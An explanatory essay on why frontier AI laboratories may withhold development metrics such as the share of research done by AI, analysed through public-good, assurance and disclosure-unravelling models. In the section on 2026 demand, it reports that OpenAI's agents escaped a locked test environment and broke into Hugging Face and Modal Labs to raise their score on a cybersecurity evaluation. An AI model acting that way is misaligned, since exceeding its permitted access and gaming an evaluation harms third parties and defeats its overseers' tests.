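# Sharing AI development metrics between laboratories: the collective action problem and voluntary commitments

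## Development metrics and the difficulty of sharing them

Development metrics are figures about how a company builds AI, such as how much of its research is now done by AI systems, how it divides its compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI) and how fast its unreleased models are improving. They differ from test scores, which measure what a finished model can do. AI laboratories have these figures for their own work, but outsiders do not. The metrics that matter most are those of the frontier laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others), which train the most capable general-purpose models.

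Most of the interest in development metrics concerns AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, progress could become too fast for people to follow. Outsiders struggle to tell whether this is happening. After a workshop with laboratory staff, officials and academics, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

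Better measurement and wider sharing look like the obvious remedy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, describes the obstacle to both as a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all contributed, but each has reason not to contribute alone.

### From research idea to released model

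Development begins with research. Staff propose a change to the data, the model's architecture or the training procedure, and try it on small models before spending heavily. Toner and colleagues divide the labor between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute, and research engineers, who write code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. AI has taken over more of the engineering than of the decisions about what to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude could match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still lagged well behind them in choosing goals. Metrics from this stage include the share of code that AI writes, the share of compute that goes to experiments, and how often a person has to correct an AI agent or take over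 mid-task.

Changes that survive go into pretraining, in which a large model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. A laboratory counts the operations this takes and tracks pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it did not train on. Loss tends to fall smoothly, so researchers can use the loss curve to compare a new recipe with an old one long before the model is fit to use, and a competitor who saw the curve could learn from it too.

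A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet very good at carrying out tasks. Reinforcement learning improves this ability. The model attempts problems in practice environments, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. For this stage, a laboratory can measure how many environments it has, how much compute it spends on them, and how much of the building and grading is done by AI. One employee of a frontier laboratory told the workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments, far more than they could have made alone.

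Toner and colleagues found that laboratories often use new models for AI research before releasing them. In March 2026, for instance, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff on how much Claude Mythos Preview raised their output, and it announced the model on April 7. The public does not see this period of internal use, when a model can help build its successor. The metrics of interest are how much work the model does, how well people oversee it, and how far ahead it is of any model on sale. Outsiders can run their own tests only once the model is released.

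### What a benchmark score leaves out

Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems that produces a score. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated a break in the trend to April 2024, after which the best score on the index rose about 90% faster than before. Epoch didn't need any laboratory's cooperation to calculate this, but it could say nothing about the cause except that the break roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

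The same rise in benchmark scores could come from more compute, better ideas, a bigger staff, or AI doing more of the research. The cause affects what to expect the following year, because progress that depends on spending slows when spending does, while automated research may produce better AI that speeds up the research further. Anthropic wrote in June that public benchmarks cannot show how AI affects the speed of AI development, and that the evidence has to come from within the companies.

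A laboratory can also run benchmarks on models it has not yet released, and the scores can indicate how fast its internal development is moving. Analysts disagree over how to interpret such scores. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, contrasted Anthropic's own benchmarking, which suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, with Epoch's independent benchmarking, which showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

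### Four acts that "sharing" can mean

People who want laboratories to share their metrics may want them to do any of four things: measure, measure in a common way, report the results to a restricted party, or publish them. Each has its own drawbacks, and a company can do some without the others.

AI's effect on productivity is hard to measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The median estimate in a staff poll was about four times as much output as without AI, which Anthropic also thought was too high.

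Unless laboratories measure in a common way, even honest ones can publish percentages that nobody can compare, because the same number may mean different things at different companies. A dispute over Anthropic's productivity figure illustrates the problem. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research doubted this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guessed that, if uplift means how much faster each person works, a fivefold speedup would double progress, whereas Anthropic's statement implied fortyfold. This eightfold difference could remain even if both agreed on every survey answer, because they could still interpret the answers differently.

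A laboratory can share its figures confidentially with an evaluator, a government office or a rival. The non-profit METR, which evaluates frontier models, spent about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

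Publishing metrics lets everyone see them, including rivals. Anthropic published some in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. The redactions two months later show the limits of what the company was willing to publish. It let METR see a good deal that it would not let competitors read, which suggests that for at least some metrics the obstacle to sharing is who would see them.

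### Why demand rose in 2026

When Toner and colleagues held their workshop in July 2025, automated AI research was a specialist concern, but a year later it was front-page news. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to a series of company disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

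A week later, employees of the frontier laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories argued that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that this could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

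The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter and a tally of its signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By that tally, which relied on LinkedIn headcounts, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed on the first day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

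The letter contains no request for metrics, but Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, argued in a personal statement for starting with stronger transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. He reasoned that the public and policymakers cannot decide democratically about things they have no information on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of capable agents could go wrong. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits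 to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, embedding outside evaluators, which Amodei called the key to verifying any pacing promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for OpenAI in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

Amodei also said that a company's own reports fall short because, although Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) read this as a concession that a long report is not necessarily a complete one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself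 at all. This objection also applies to metrics, since a company that defines the measure, takes the measurement and publishes the result can flatter itself at each step, intentionally or not.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Enforcing these limits would require an agreed way to measure the speed of AI development.

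### Who wants the figures, and for which decisions

Sarma and colleagues suggest that government agencies tie their contingency plans to observable triggers. One of their examples is a development metric, the share of AI research that AI systems automate. If it exceeded 50%, planners who assume advanced AI will arrive slowly would have to revise that assumption. IFP wants policymakers to set thresholds for particular kinds of automated research, and to steer compute and talent elsewhere when a company crosses one. It judges policymakers "poorly equipped" to measure or forecast the pace of change, and its first recommendation is that companies publish information on trends and risks in automation.

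Evaluators need the figures to check whether a company keeps its promises. Laboratories can use one another's figures, since a company deciding whether to slow down would like to know how fast its competitors are moving. The public's interest is the one Wolfe described. Chan and Huamani (2026) observed in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, until METR's inspection, details about the technology and its risks had come primarily from the companies themselves.

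The figures may help less than their advocates hope, for two reasons. First, Toner and colleagues found that experts who foresee runaway acceleration and experts who foresee a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their disagreement. Toner and colleagues still thought better indicators were worth having. Second, the decision the figures would inform remains vague. Leicht (2026) wrote of pacing, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that "no one knows what that means". Thresholds on compute, the share of research that is automated, and the growth of test scores would each require a different metric.

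### The RAND claim

In the last of their eight recommendations, Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI is accelerating AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. They write that frontier laboratories are best placed to track it and should develop standardized monitoring now, in formats that would allow wider sharing if coordination became necessary. But individual laboratories "may be reluctant to develop or share such metrics unilaterally" because of competitive pressure and worries about regulatory or reputational consequences. Establishing baseline measurement practices may therefore require industry coordination, through either voluntary commitments modeled on the companies' existing safety policies or information-sharing agreements that a government facilitates. Otherwise, outsiders would have to infer automation from indirect signals, which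 they judge "would be far less reliable".

The passage is worded cautiously, with a "may" at each main step of its argument. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting of the report, and human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised the text. The passage describes the reticence of the laboratories that made these models. RAND put the report through its own quality assurance, but the passage is still better read as a hypothesis to check than as an expert finding about what laboratories think.

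The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is a fair example of what an interested outsider can infer from a published chart. Anthropic had plotted its models' ECI scores and estimated how much the trend had steepened. It found that growth sped up 1.86 times if the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it was placed at the next model, Opus 4.6. The blogger read the scores off the graph by eye and estimated a jump of about eight points in two months, or roughly six months of progress at the earlier rate. The 4.28 figure implied 8.6 months. That chart covered capability, but outsiders often have no chart for the share of research that AI performs.

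Anthropic said it made its redactions because it feared helping other developers, which directly supports the claim that competition discourages sharing. The evidence here includes no comparable admission of regulatory or reputational worries.

Axios likened the problem that the letter's signatories described to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has reason to defect. In their case, AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. A laboratory that shares a metric alone risks less, because it gives up some secrecy but keeps its models, customers and pace. The value of that secrecy depends on the metric and on who receives it. In September, Anthropic judged that three measurements were worth disclosing, but in November it judged that most of METR's best evidence should stay secret.

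## Why a laboratory may keep its figures private

A laboratory that publishes a development metric bears the disadvantages alone, while rivals, officials and the public can all use the figure. Whether publishing still makes sense depends partly on what other laboratories do, which is a question for game theory. It also depends on what outsiders would assume if the laboratory withheld the figure, which economists have studied mainly in connection with company accounts.

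### A public good with five contributors

Suppose there are five laboratories. Publishing its figures harms a laboratory by 8 units, which combine money, lost lead and trouble with officials. Each published set of figures benefits every laboratory, including the publisher, by 3 units. The figures are a public good because the publisher cannot stop anyone from using them, and one reader's use doesn't leave less for others.

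Each disclosure benefits the five laboratories by 15 in total, or 3 each, but the laboratory that publishes loses 8. The group gains 7 overall, while the publisher ends up 5 worse off than if it had withheld its figures, whatever the others do. If nobody else publishes, a laboratory gets −5 by publishing and 0 by withholding. If all four others publish, it gets 7 by publishing and 12 by withholding. Game theorists call withholding a dominant strategy because it is the better choice in every case. All five laboratories therefore withhold and get 0, although each would have got 7 if all had published.

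The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever disclosure harms a laboratory more than it benefits that laboratory, but less than it benefits the group. No laboratory has to be malicious or mistaken for this to happen. A laboratory could sincerely want every laboratory to publish and still do better by keeping its own figures private.

A smaller group can still gain a little by publishing. If three laboratories publish, each receives a benefit of 9 and loses 8 by publishing, for a net gain of 1. If they also agree that the deal ends when any of them leaves, each prefers to stay, because leaving would return it to 0. But the two laboratories outside the deal each receive the 9 without publishing, so every laboratory would rather be one of those two.

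### Figures that are useful only together

Suppose instead that one laboratory's figures are worthless by themselves, but a complete set from all five is worth 15 to each laboratory. Publishing still reduces a laboratory's payoff by 8, so each still gets 7 if everyone publishes.

A laboratory that drops out now gets 0 because the set is incomplete, so its best choice is to publish if the other four do. If even one of them holds back, a laboratory that publishes loses 8. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no laboratory can do better by changing only its own choice: all five publish, or none does. Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

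| Other laboratories that publish | Public good: publish | Public good: withhold | Assurance: publish | Assurance: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | −8 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a laboratory's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. It should publish if the chance that all four others publish is above 8/15, or about 53%. Even if each of the four is 80% likely to publish, independently of the rest, the chance that all do is only 41%, so the fifth laboratory should keep its figures private. If each is 90% likely to publish, the chance is 66% and the fifth should publish too. With only two laboratories, a 53% chance that the other publishes would be enough.

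Sharing real metrics falls somewhere between these two games. Outsiders can learn about one company from the share of its research that AI performs, even if no other company reports. But they need figures from several laboratories, measured in the same way, to tell whether research is speeding up across the industry or whether a laboratory that slowed down would fall behind. The more a metric's usefulness depends on comparison between laboratories, the closer sharing it comes to the assurance game.

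Sarma and colleagues applied the phrase "collective action problem" to metrics, but the phrase can describe more than one kind of game. An older definition, by the social theorist Jon Elster, required that each party do better by defecting whatever the others do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, deliberately loosened it so that defecting only has to be better given what each party expects the others to do. Under the looser definition, five laboratories that all withhold because each expects the rest to withhold have a collective action problem even in the assurance game.

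### What a promise can change

The difference matters for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. In the assurance game, a promise may be enough, because a laboratory that expects the others to keep their word has no reason to break its own. To make that expectation credible, the laboratories could agree on a common format, make the commitment binding only once all five have signed, and publish on the same day.

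In the public-good game, the same promise doesn't change any payoffs. A signatory still gains 5 by failing to deliver or delivering something too vague to use. The framework would have to attach a penalty of more than 5 to breaking the promise, through embarrassment, lost customers or attention from a regulator.

Repeated reporting can give a laboratory some reason not to withhold its figures. Suppose the laboratories report every quarter, and one failure to report ends the arrangement for good. A laboratory that withholds gets 12 once and nothing afterward, instead of 7 every quarter. It does better to keep publishing if it values a payoff next quarter at more than 5/12, or about 42%, of the same payoff now. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, which is easier to solve. They say any change that solves the dilemma would also solve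 the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

If AI progress is very fast, development may resemble a game played only once, because regulation, liability and retaliation would come too late to matter. A laboratory that expects automated research to put it far ahead within a year has little reason to care about losing access to its rivals' figures the year after. The threat of retaliation would therefore be weakest during a runaway acceleration, when outsiders would most want the metrics.

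### The unravelling argument

Both games leave out what outsiders infer when a laboratory withholds its figures. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this inference can be strong enough to force full disclosure. In the survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) says that nearly all later research on the subject is based on the idea that rational buyers can "unravel" withheld information.

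Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the pressure to disclose with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 show their grades. The rest average 2.9, so an employer will assume that anyone who withholds their grades has a 2.9, and every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 also have a reason to show their grades. This continues until everyone has a reason to disclose except the student with a 2.0, who is indifferent.

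The argument works for any spread of values. Outsiders assume that each silent laboratory has the silent group's average value, but if the values vary, some laboratories are above that average. Those laboratories leave the group by publishing their figures, the average drops, and others are then above the new average.

Suppose customers and officials want people to review a large share of AI agents' work. The laboratory with the highest share would publish its figure, the next highest would publish to avoid looking like the worst, and competition would lead the rest to follow. If laboratories behaved this way, there would be no collective action problem to solve. But this reasoning assumes that published figures are truthful, that publishing is free, that everyone knows each laboratory has the figure, and that readers take silence to mean the figure is low.

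Withholding a figure probably hurts a laboratory less than disclosure theory implies, because the theory assumes that readers will be skeptical enough about silence. That assumption failed in the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). One player privately knew a value and could reveal it to another, who had to guess it. Players disclosed favorable values and withheld unfavorable ones, but many guessers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read laboratory metrics get hardly any such feedback, because they rarely learn later what an unpublished figure was.

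Readers may also not know whether a laboratory has a figure to share. In a 1985 model by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye, which Smith sets out, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed. If the quality of a laboratory's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of all laboratories have not measured it, those that have will withhold anything below about 0.41, because readers must allow for the possibility that a silent laboratory has no figure. The model fits AI research automation well because there is no standard way to measure it, so a laboratory can plausibly say that it has no reliable number.

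A laboratory also has a reason not to measure. Verrecchia points out that a firm can often do better by deciding never to learn something than by learning it and then choosing whether to reveal it. This could explain why laboratories might be reluctant even to develop metrics, as Sarma and colleagues suggested.

### What a proprietary cost changes

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia answered the unravelling argument by dropping its assumption that publishing is free. He added a proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses when rivals, regulators or critics use the information it discloses. Even a small proprietary cost stops the unravelling partway.

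Let the quality of a laboratory's figure, x, again lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Readers value the laboratory at x if it publishes, and publishing costs c. Suppose that laboratories below some threshold T stay silent. Their average quality is T/2, so readers value silence at T/2. A laboratory exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

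With c = 0.2, the threshold for publishing is a quality of 0.4. Readers value a silent laboratory at 0.2, the average quality of laboratories below the threshold. A laboratory at 0.5 publishes because it gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by doing so and would get only 0.2 by staying silent. A laboratory at 0.3 would get only 0.1 by publishing, so it withholds its figures. Four in ten laboratories withhold, and even readers who know all of this cannot tell whether a silent laboratory is at 0.05 or 0.35.

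The threshold is twice the cost because withholding by some laboratories makes it more attractive to others. If readers valued a silent laboratory at 0, only laboratories below 0.2 would withhold their figures. But those laboratories average 0.1, so readers would value silence at 0.1, and laboratories up to 0.3 would then withhold too. That raises the value of silence to 0.15 and the threshold to 0.35, and the process continues until the threshold reaches 0.4. When the cost reaches 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and no laboratory publishes. When the cost is zero, the threshold falls to 0 and unravelling returns.

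If a laboratory in this model could commit to a policy before learning its figure, it would choose never to publish. With c = 0.2, a laboratory that decides case by case can expect 0.38, which is the mean quality of 0.5 minus a 60% chance of losing 0.2. If it never publishes, readers can infer nothing from its silence and value it at 0.5. If it always publishes, it can expect 0.3. Smith notes that, in general, the disclosure cost is a pure loss to the firm, since disclosure does not change its price on average. Society may still gain if rivals can use the information, as in the public-good problem. A firm that calls all internal metrics confidential may have nothing in particular to hide and may just be following the policy that suits it best.

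The proprietary cost of revealing a figure can fall over time, for example once other laboratories have copied the training method behind it. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the original article, that if the cost falls with age, so does the threshold. In the example, if the cost fell from 0.2 today to 0.05 next year, the threshold would drop from 0.4 to 0.1, and a laboratory would release next year most of what it withheld this year. However, the delay may make the figure useless for deciding whether to slow down.

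Whether a figure carries a proprietary cost depends on how rivals react to it. Smith separates news that leads competitors to produce less, such as proof that a firm has a cheaper process of its own, from news that leads them to produce more, such as proof of strong demand for a product they all sell. A firm is happy to release good news that discourages rivals, since investors like it too, so the unravelling argument applies again. Releasing good news that encourages rivals hurts the firm. An automation figure could have either effect. If a laboratory reported that AI does a quarter of its research, a competitor might decide that it cannot catch up, or it might conclude that the approach works and is worth more compute. The second reaction would be weaker if the competitor had already decided to automate its research, and IFP reports that several frontier companies have the explicit goal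 of doing so. These companies would learn little that they would act on from a bare percentage, but a good deal from an account of the methods that produced it.

Verrecchia acknowledges how much these results depend on their assumptions. The models suggest that more competition encourages disclosure when a newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market, but discourages it when the competitors are already producing. The theory is more useful for explaining why nondisclosure can persist than for predicting how much of it there will be.

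### Investors and regulators reading the same number

In all of these examples, readers agree about what counts as good news, but they don't agree about automation figures. A laboratory that publishes a figure showing that AI performs most of its research is telling investors that it will move faster and spend less on staff. It is also telling regulators, who see the same figure, that people may be losing track of what happens inside the laboratory.

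To add the regulator to the example, keep the publishing cost at 0.2 and let x be how far a laboratory has automated its research, which investors like. Suppose a regulator steps in whenever its best estimate of x is above 0.8, which costs the laboratory 0.4. Laboratories above 0.8 now prefer silence, since even one at 1.0 would get only 0.4 by publishing. The silent group therefore contains the laboratories below T and those above 0.8, and its average x is (T²/2 + 0.18)/(T + 0.2). Setting this equal to T − 0.2 gives T² = 0.44, so T is about 0.66.

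Only laboratories between 0.66 and 0.80 publish, about 14% of the total, compared with 60% without a regulator. Those above 0.80 stay silent to hide their figures from the regulator, which raises investors' valuation of a silent laboratory to 0.46. Some laboratories in the middle that used to publish then prefer to stay silent too. Smith describes a similar 1990 model by the economist Alfred Wagenhofer, in which a firm may disclose only moderate values when good news can provoke someone into harming it.

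Officials can then infer little from a laboratory's silence about whether its figure is high or low. The laboratory could have automated hardly anything or nearly everything, and those are the two cases that officials most need to tell apart. The example assumes that the regulator leaves silent laboratories alone. If the regulator treated silence as a reason to inspect, laboratories would have less reason to hide their figures.

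Sharing figures in confidence solves only part of the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a summary of a paper that proposes such metrics, suggests that some may be too sensitive to share beyond select parties, such as governments or third-party auditors. A confidential report to a government keeps the figure from rivals but gives it to the party most likely to act against the laboratory. Reporting to an auditor with no power to regulate avoids both problems if the auditor does not pass the figure on.

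Having both investors and regulators as an audience can make a laboratory's published figures more believable. The laboratory would be tempted to exaggerate its automation if only investors were reading and to play it down if only regulators were, so when both read the same statement, each temptation works against the other. Verrecchia cites several models in which this makes a firm's claims more credible, although the firm doesn't reveal everything in any of them. The effect disappears if the laboratory can give each audience a different number in private.

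### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, all three of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, were writing about investment in safety, and their framework carries over to metrics fairly directly. They ask when a company should cooperate if it is unsure what the others will do. Let p be the probability it assigns to the others cooperating. It receives *a* if everyone cooperates, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the others cooperate and *d* if nobody cooperates. It should cooperate when

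p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose the other four laboratories either all publish or all withhold their figures. In the public-good game, *a* is 7, *b* is −5, *c* is 12 and *d* is 0. The left side of the inequality is then 12p − 5 and the right side is 12p, so no amount of confidence that the others will publish makes publishing worthwhile. In the assurance game, *b* is −8 and *c* is 0, and p must exceed the 53% found earlier. Askell and colleagues draw five conditions from the inequality, one for each quantity in it, and a sharing arrangement could try to change any of these quantities.

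They call a large p *high trust*. For metrics, a laboratory has to trust both that the others will publish and that their figures will be honest and comparable. It can see whether they publish, but usually has no way to check the figures. A company that is open about its actions gives others reason to trust it, which makes them more willing to be open too. Secrecy can likewise reduce trust and make others less open. Metrics are one of the main things a laboratory could be open about, so sharing them can help build the trust that sharing requires. The difficulty is who goes first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarizes a model of the related problem of slowing down, in which each firm hopes to stop second.

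*Shared upside*, the value of *a*, is what laboratories gain when everyone publishes. They would learn how fast their competitors are moving and whether a slowdown would leave them behind. IFP also expects published metrics to improve public policy and outside research on safety. Much of that benefit would go to people outside the laboratories, and a company that seeks only profit would ignore it. Askell and colleagues do not find such a company plausible and assume one as a kind of worst case. The July letter is some evidence for their view, since the laboratory employees who signed it asked for tools that could restrain their own employers.

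A laboratory has *low exposure* if publishing alone would not hurt it much, so that *b* is not far below *d*. This is probably the easiest condition to create. Suppose that in the assurance game each laboratory gives its figures to a trusted holder, who releases them only if all five laboratories submit and otherwise returns them unread. A laboratory that submits alone then loses almost nothing, so *b* rises from −8 to about 0, and even a small chance that the others will take part makes submitting worthwhile. In the public-good game, a holder who passed on whatever it received to everyone would achieve nothing, because the reason to withhold figures there has little to do with the risk of being the only one to share them.

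A *low advantage*, meaning a small gain from withholding while others share, would help in that game. If only contributors may see the figures, a laboratory that withholds gets 0 instead of 12. The inequality becomes 12p − 5 > 0, which holds when p is above about 42%, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. This works only for figures that circulate privately, because anyone can read a public document. The public and most policymakers want publication, which is the form of sharing most open to free-riding.

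The advantage also depends on how close the competitors are. Askell and colleagues argue that close frontrunners make a collective action problem worse, because each has more to gain from not reciprocating. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* illustrates how such free-riding could work under a more drastic proposal, which would require laboratories to let rivals' researchers use any model they deploy internally. In the essay's example, Anthropic builds the best coding model, and Google DeepMind combines it with better scientific data to produce a better scientific model. The essay presents this as a benefit, because it would make racing to automate research less profitable, but the same prospect gives a laboratory a reason not to share voluntarily. A metric reveals much less than a model does, though it can still help a rival decide where to put its effort.

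The fifth condition, *shared downside*, is that *d* should be bad, meaning that everyone should suffer if nobody shares. Regulation is the obvious way this could happen. IFP warns that if serious risks appear and nobody has prepared, political pressure could produce poorly designed or draconian measures, such as a ban on new data centers. A laboratory that takes this warning seriously has a reason to publish now.

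Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, model this incentive with two firms competing for an investor's money. Each firm chooses how informative its reports will be, and a regulator then decides whether to impose a costly standard. The threat makes firms disclose more, but mostly just enough to make regulation not worth its cost. When regulation is relatively cheap, the firms can prevent it only if one discloses more than the other, and the firm that discloses less benefits from its rival's disclosure. They conclude that self-regulation could fail because firms free-ride or cannot agree on which of them will disclose more. They also note that a regulator may sometimes need to involve only a few market leaders, not the whole industry.

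A third game arises if one laboratory's disclosures can satisfy the regulator on everyone's behalf, because each laboratory would then like another to provide them. Suppose every laboratory gains 15 if at least one publishes, and each publisher loses 8 by doing so. A lone publisher gets 7 and the others get 15. A laboratory that is confident someone else will publish should therefore keep quiet, so more trust leads to less sharing. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their notes and call it an anti-coordination game. This would be a poor outcome for metrics, because one company's figures may satisfy regulators without revealing anything about the others.

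### How well the models fit

Anthropic published previously unreported internal data in June and more in September, without waiting for a common framework. This contradicts the prediction from the public-good game that no laboratory will publish. For at least some figures, the benefits to the company of publishing must have outweighed the drawbacks.

The usual explanation for why a laboratory would publish anyway is that it benefits from doing so. Researchers may prefer to work for an open laboratory, business customers may prefer to buy from one, and officials may give it the benefit of the doubt. In the five-laboratory example, a laboratory that publishes ends up 5 worse off, so a private benefit of 6 would make publishing the better choice whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues support the general idea, citing research showing that unsafe products damage firms' reputations and noting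 that technology employees have already shown they care about the social effects of their work. But they also expect customers to have little information about how safe an AI system is, which limits how well the market can reward a careful company. None of this evidence measures how much a laboratory gains in hiring or sales by publishing a metric, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

The private benefit of publishing also probably varies by laboratory and by figure. A company that presents itself as the responsible one has more to gain from openness than a company that competes on price. Investors' opinions matter most to a firm that is about to raise money from them. Verrecchia lists a planned share issue among the reasons a manager might care about the company's present valuation, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing one. Such benefits lead laboratories to publish some figures,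 but these will tend to be the flattering ones.

Verrecchia's model does better, because it predicts that the same laboratory will publish some things and withhold others. A proprietary cost seems to explain Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment. The model's weakness is that it assumes a single fixed cost, a criticism Smith calls common. For AI metrics, the cost seems to vary at least as much as the quality. A laboratory loses little by publishing a percentage without explanation, but may lose a great deal by publishing the evidence behind it.

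IFP thinks that the harm to laboratories from disclosure is manageable. It argues that most or all frontier companies, in China as well as the United States, probably already understand the general technical metrics, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. This is plausible for well-known relationships, such as how performance improves with compute. For figures about a particular company's automation, IFP argues instead that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. That may be a good reason for a government to want the figures, but IFP is conceding that the company has something to lose, and the public interest is not part of the laboratory's payoff. IFP nevertheless opposes a legal mandate and recommends that companies publish this information voluntarily, with employees pressing their leaders to do so.

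Past practice suggests that the proprietary cost of disclosure has changed. IFP points out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. AI research was already competitive then, but much less money depended on it. If the proprietary cost has since risen while the private benefits of openness stayed roughly constant, the threshold model would predict that laboratories disclose less, which is about what happened. Growing concern about misuse could have had the same effect, and the two explanations can't be separated by timing alone.

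Simple disclosure models predict that firms reveal what flatters them, but Smith reports that managers disclose unfavorable information more often than these models can explain. A manager may disclose bad news to build a reputation for candor, or for fear of a lawsuit over staying silent. OpenAI disclosed bad news in July when it announced that its agents had broken into other companies, though those companies could have revealed it anyway. A laboratory that expects a disclosure to prompt an investigation has a reason to be less candid the next time.

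The assurance game has the least direct evidence behind it. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI, as a company would if it had been willing all along provided others did the same. But that was one exchange between two firms, and it concerned access for evaluators, not a set of figures. If it is typical, a common format and a shared publication date might be enough for metrics that would do little harm to reveal and are useful mainly in comparison. They would not be enough for the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted, because its stated objection was to what other developers could do with the information, and that objection would remain even if those developers promised to publish their own.

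## Whether sharing would make competition safer

An agreement to publish development metrics could make AI more dangerous even if every laboratory kept to it. A laboratory that learned from the figures that a rival was close behind might test less and release sooner. The assumption in the five-laboratory examples that all the laboratories would be better off if they all published may therefore be wrong.

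### A race in which precautions cost speed

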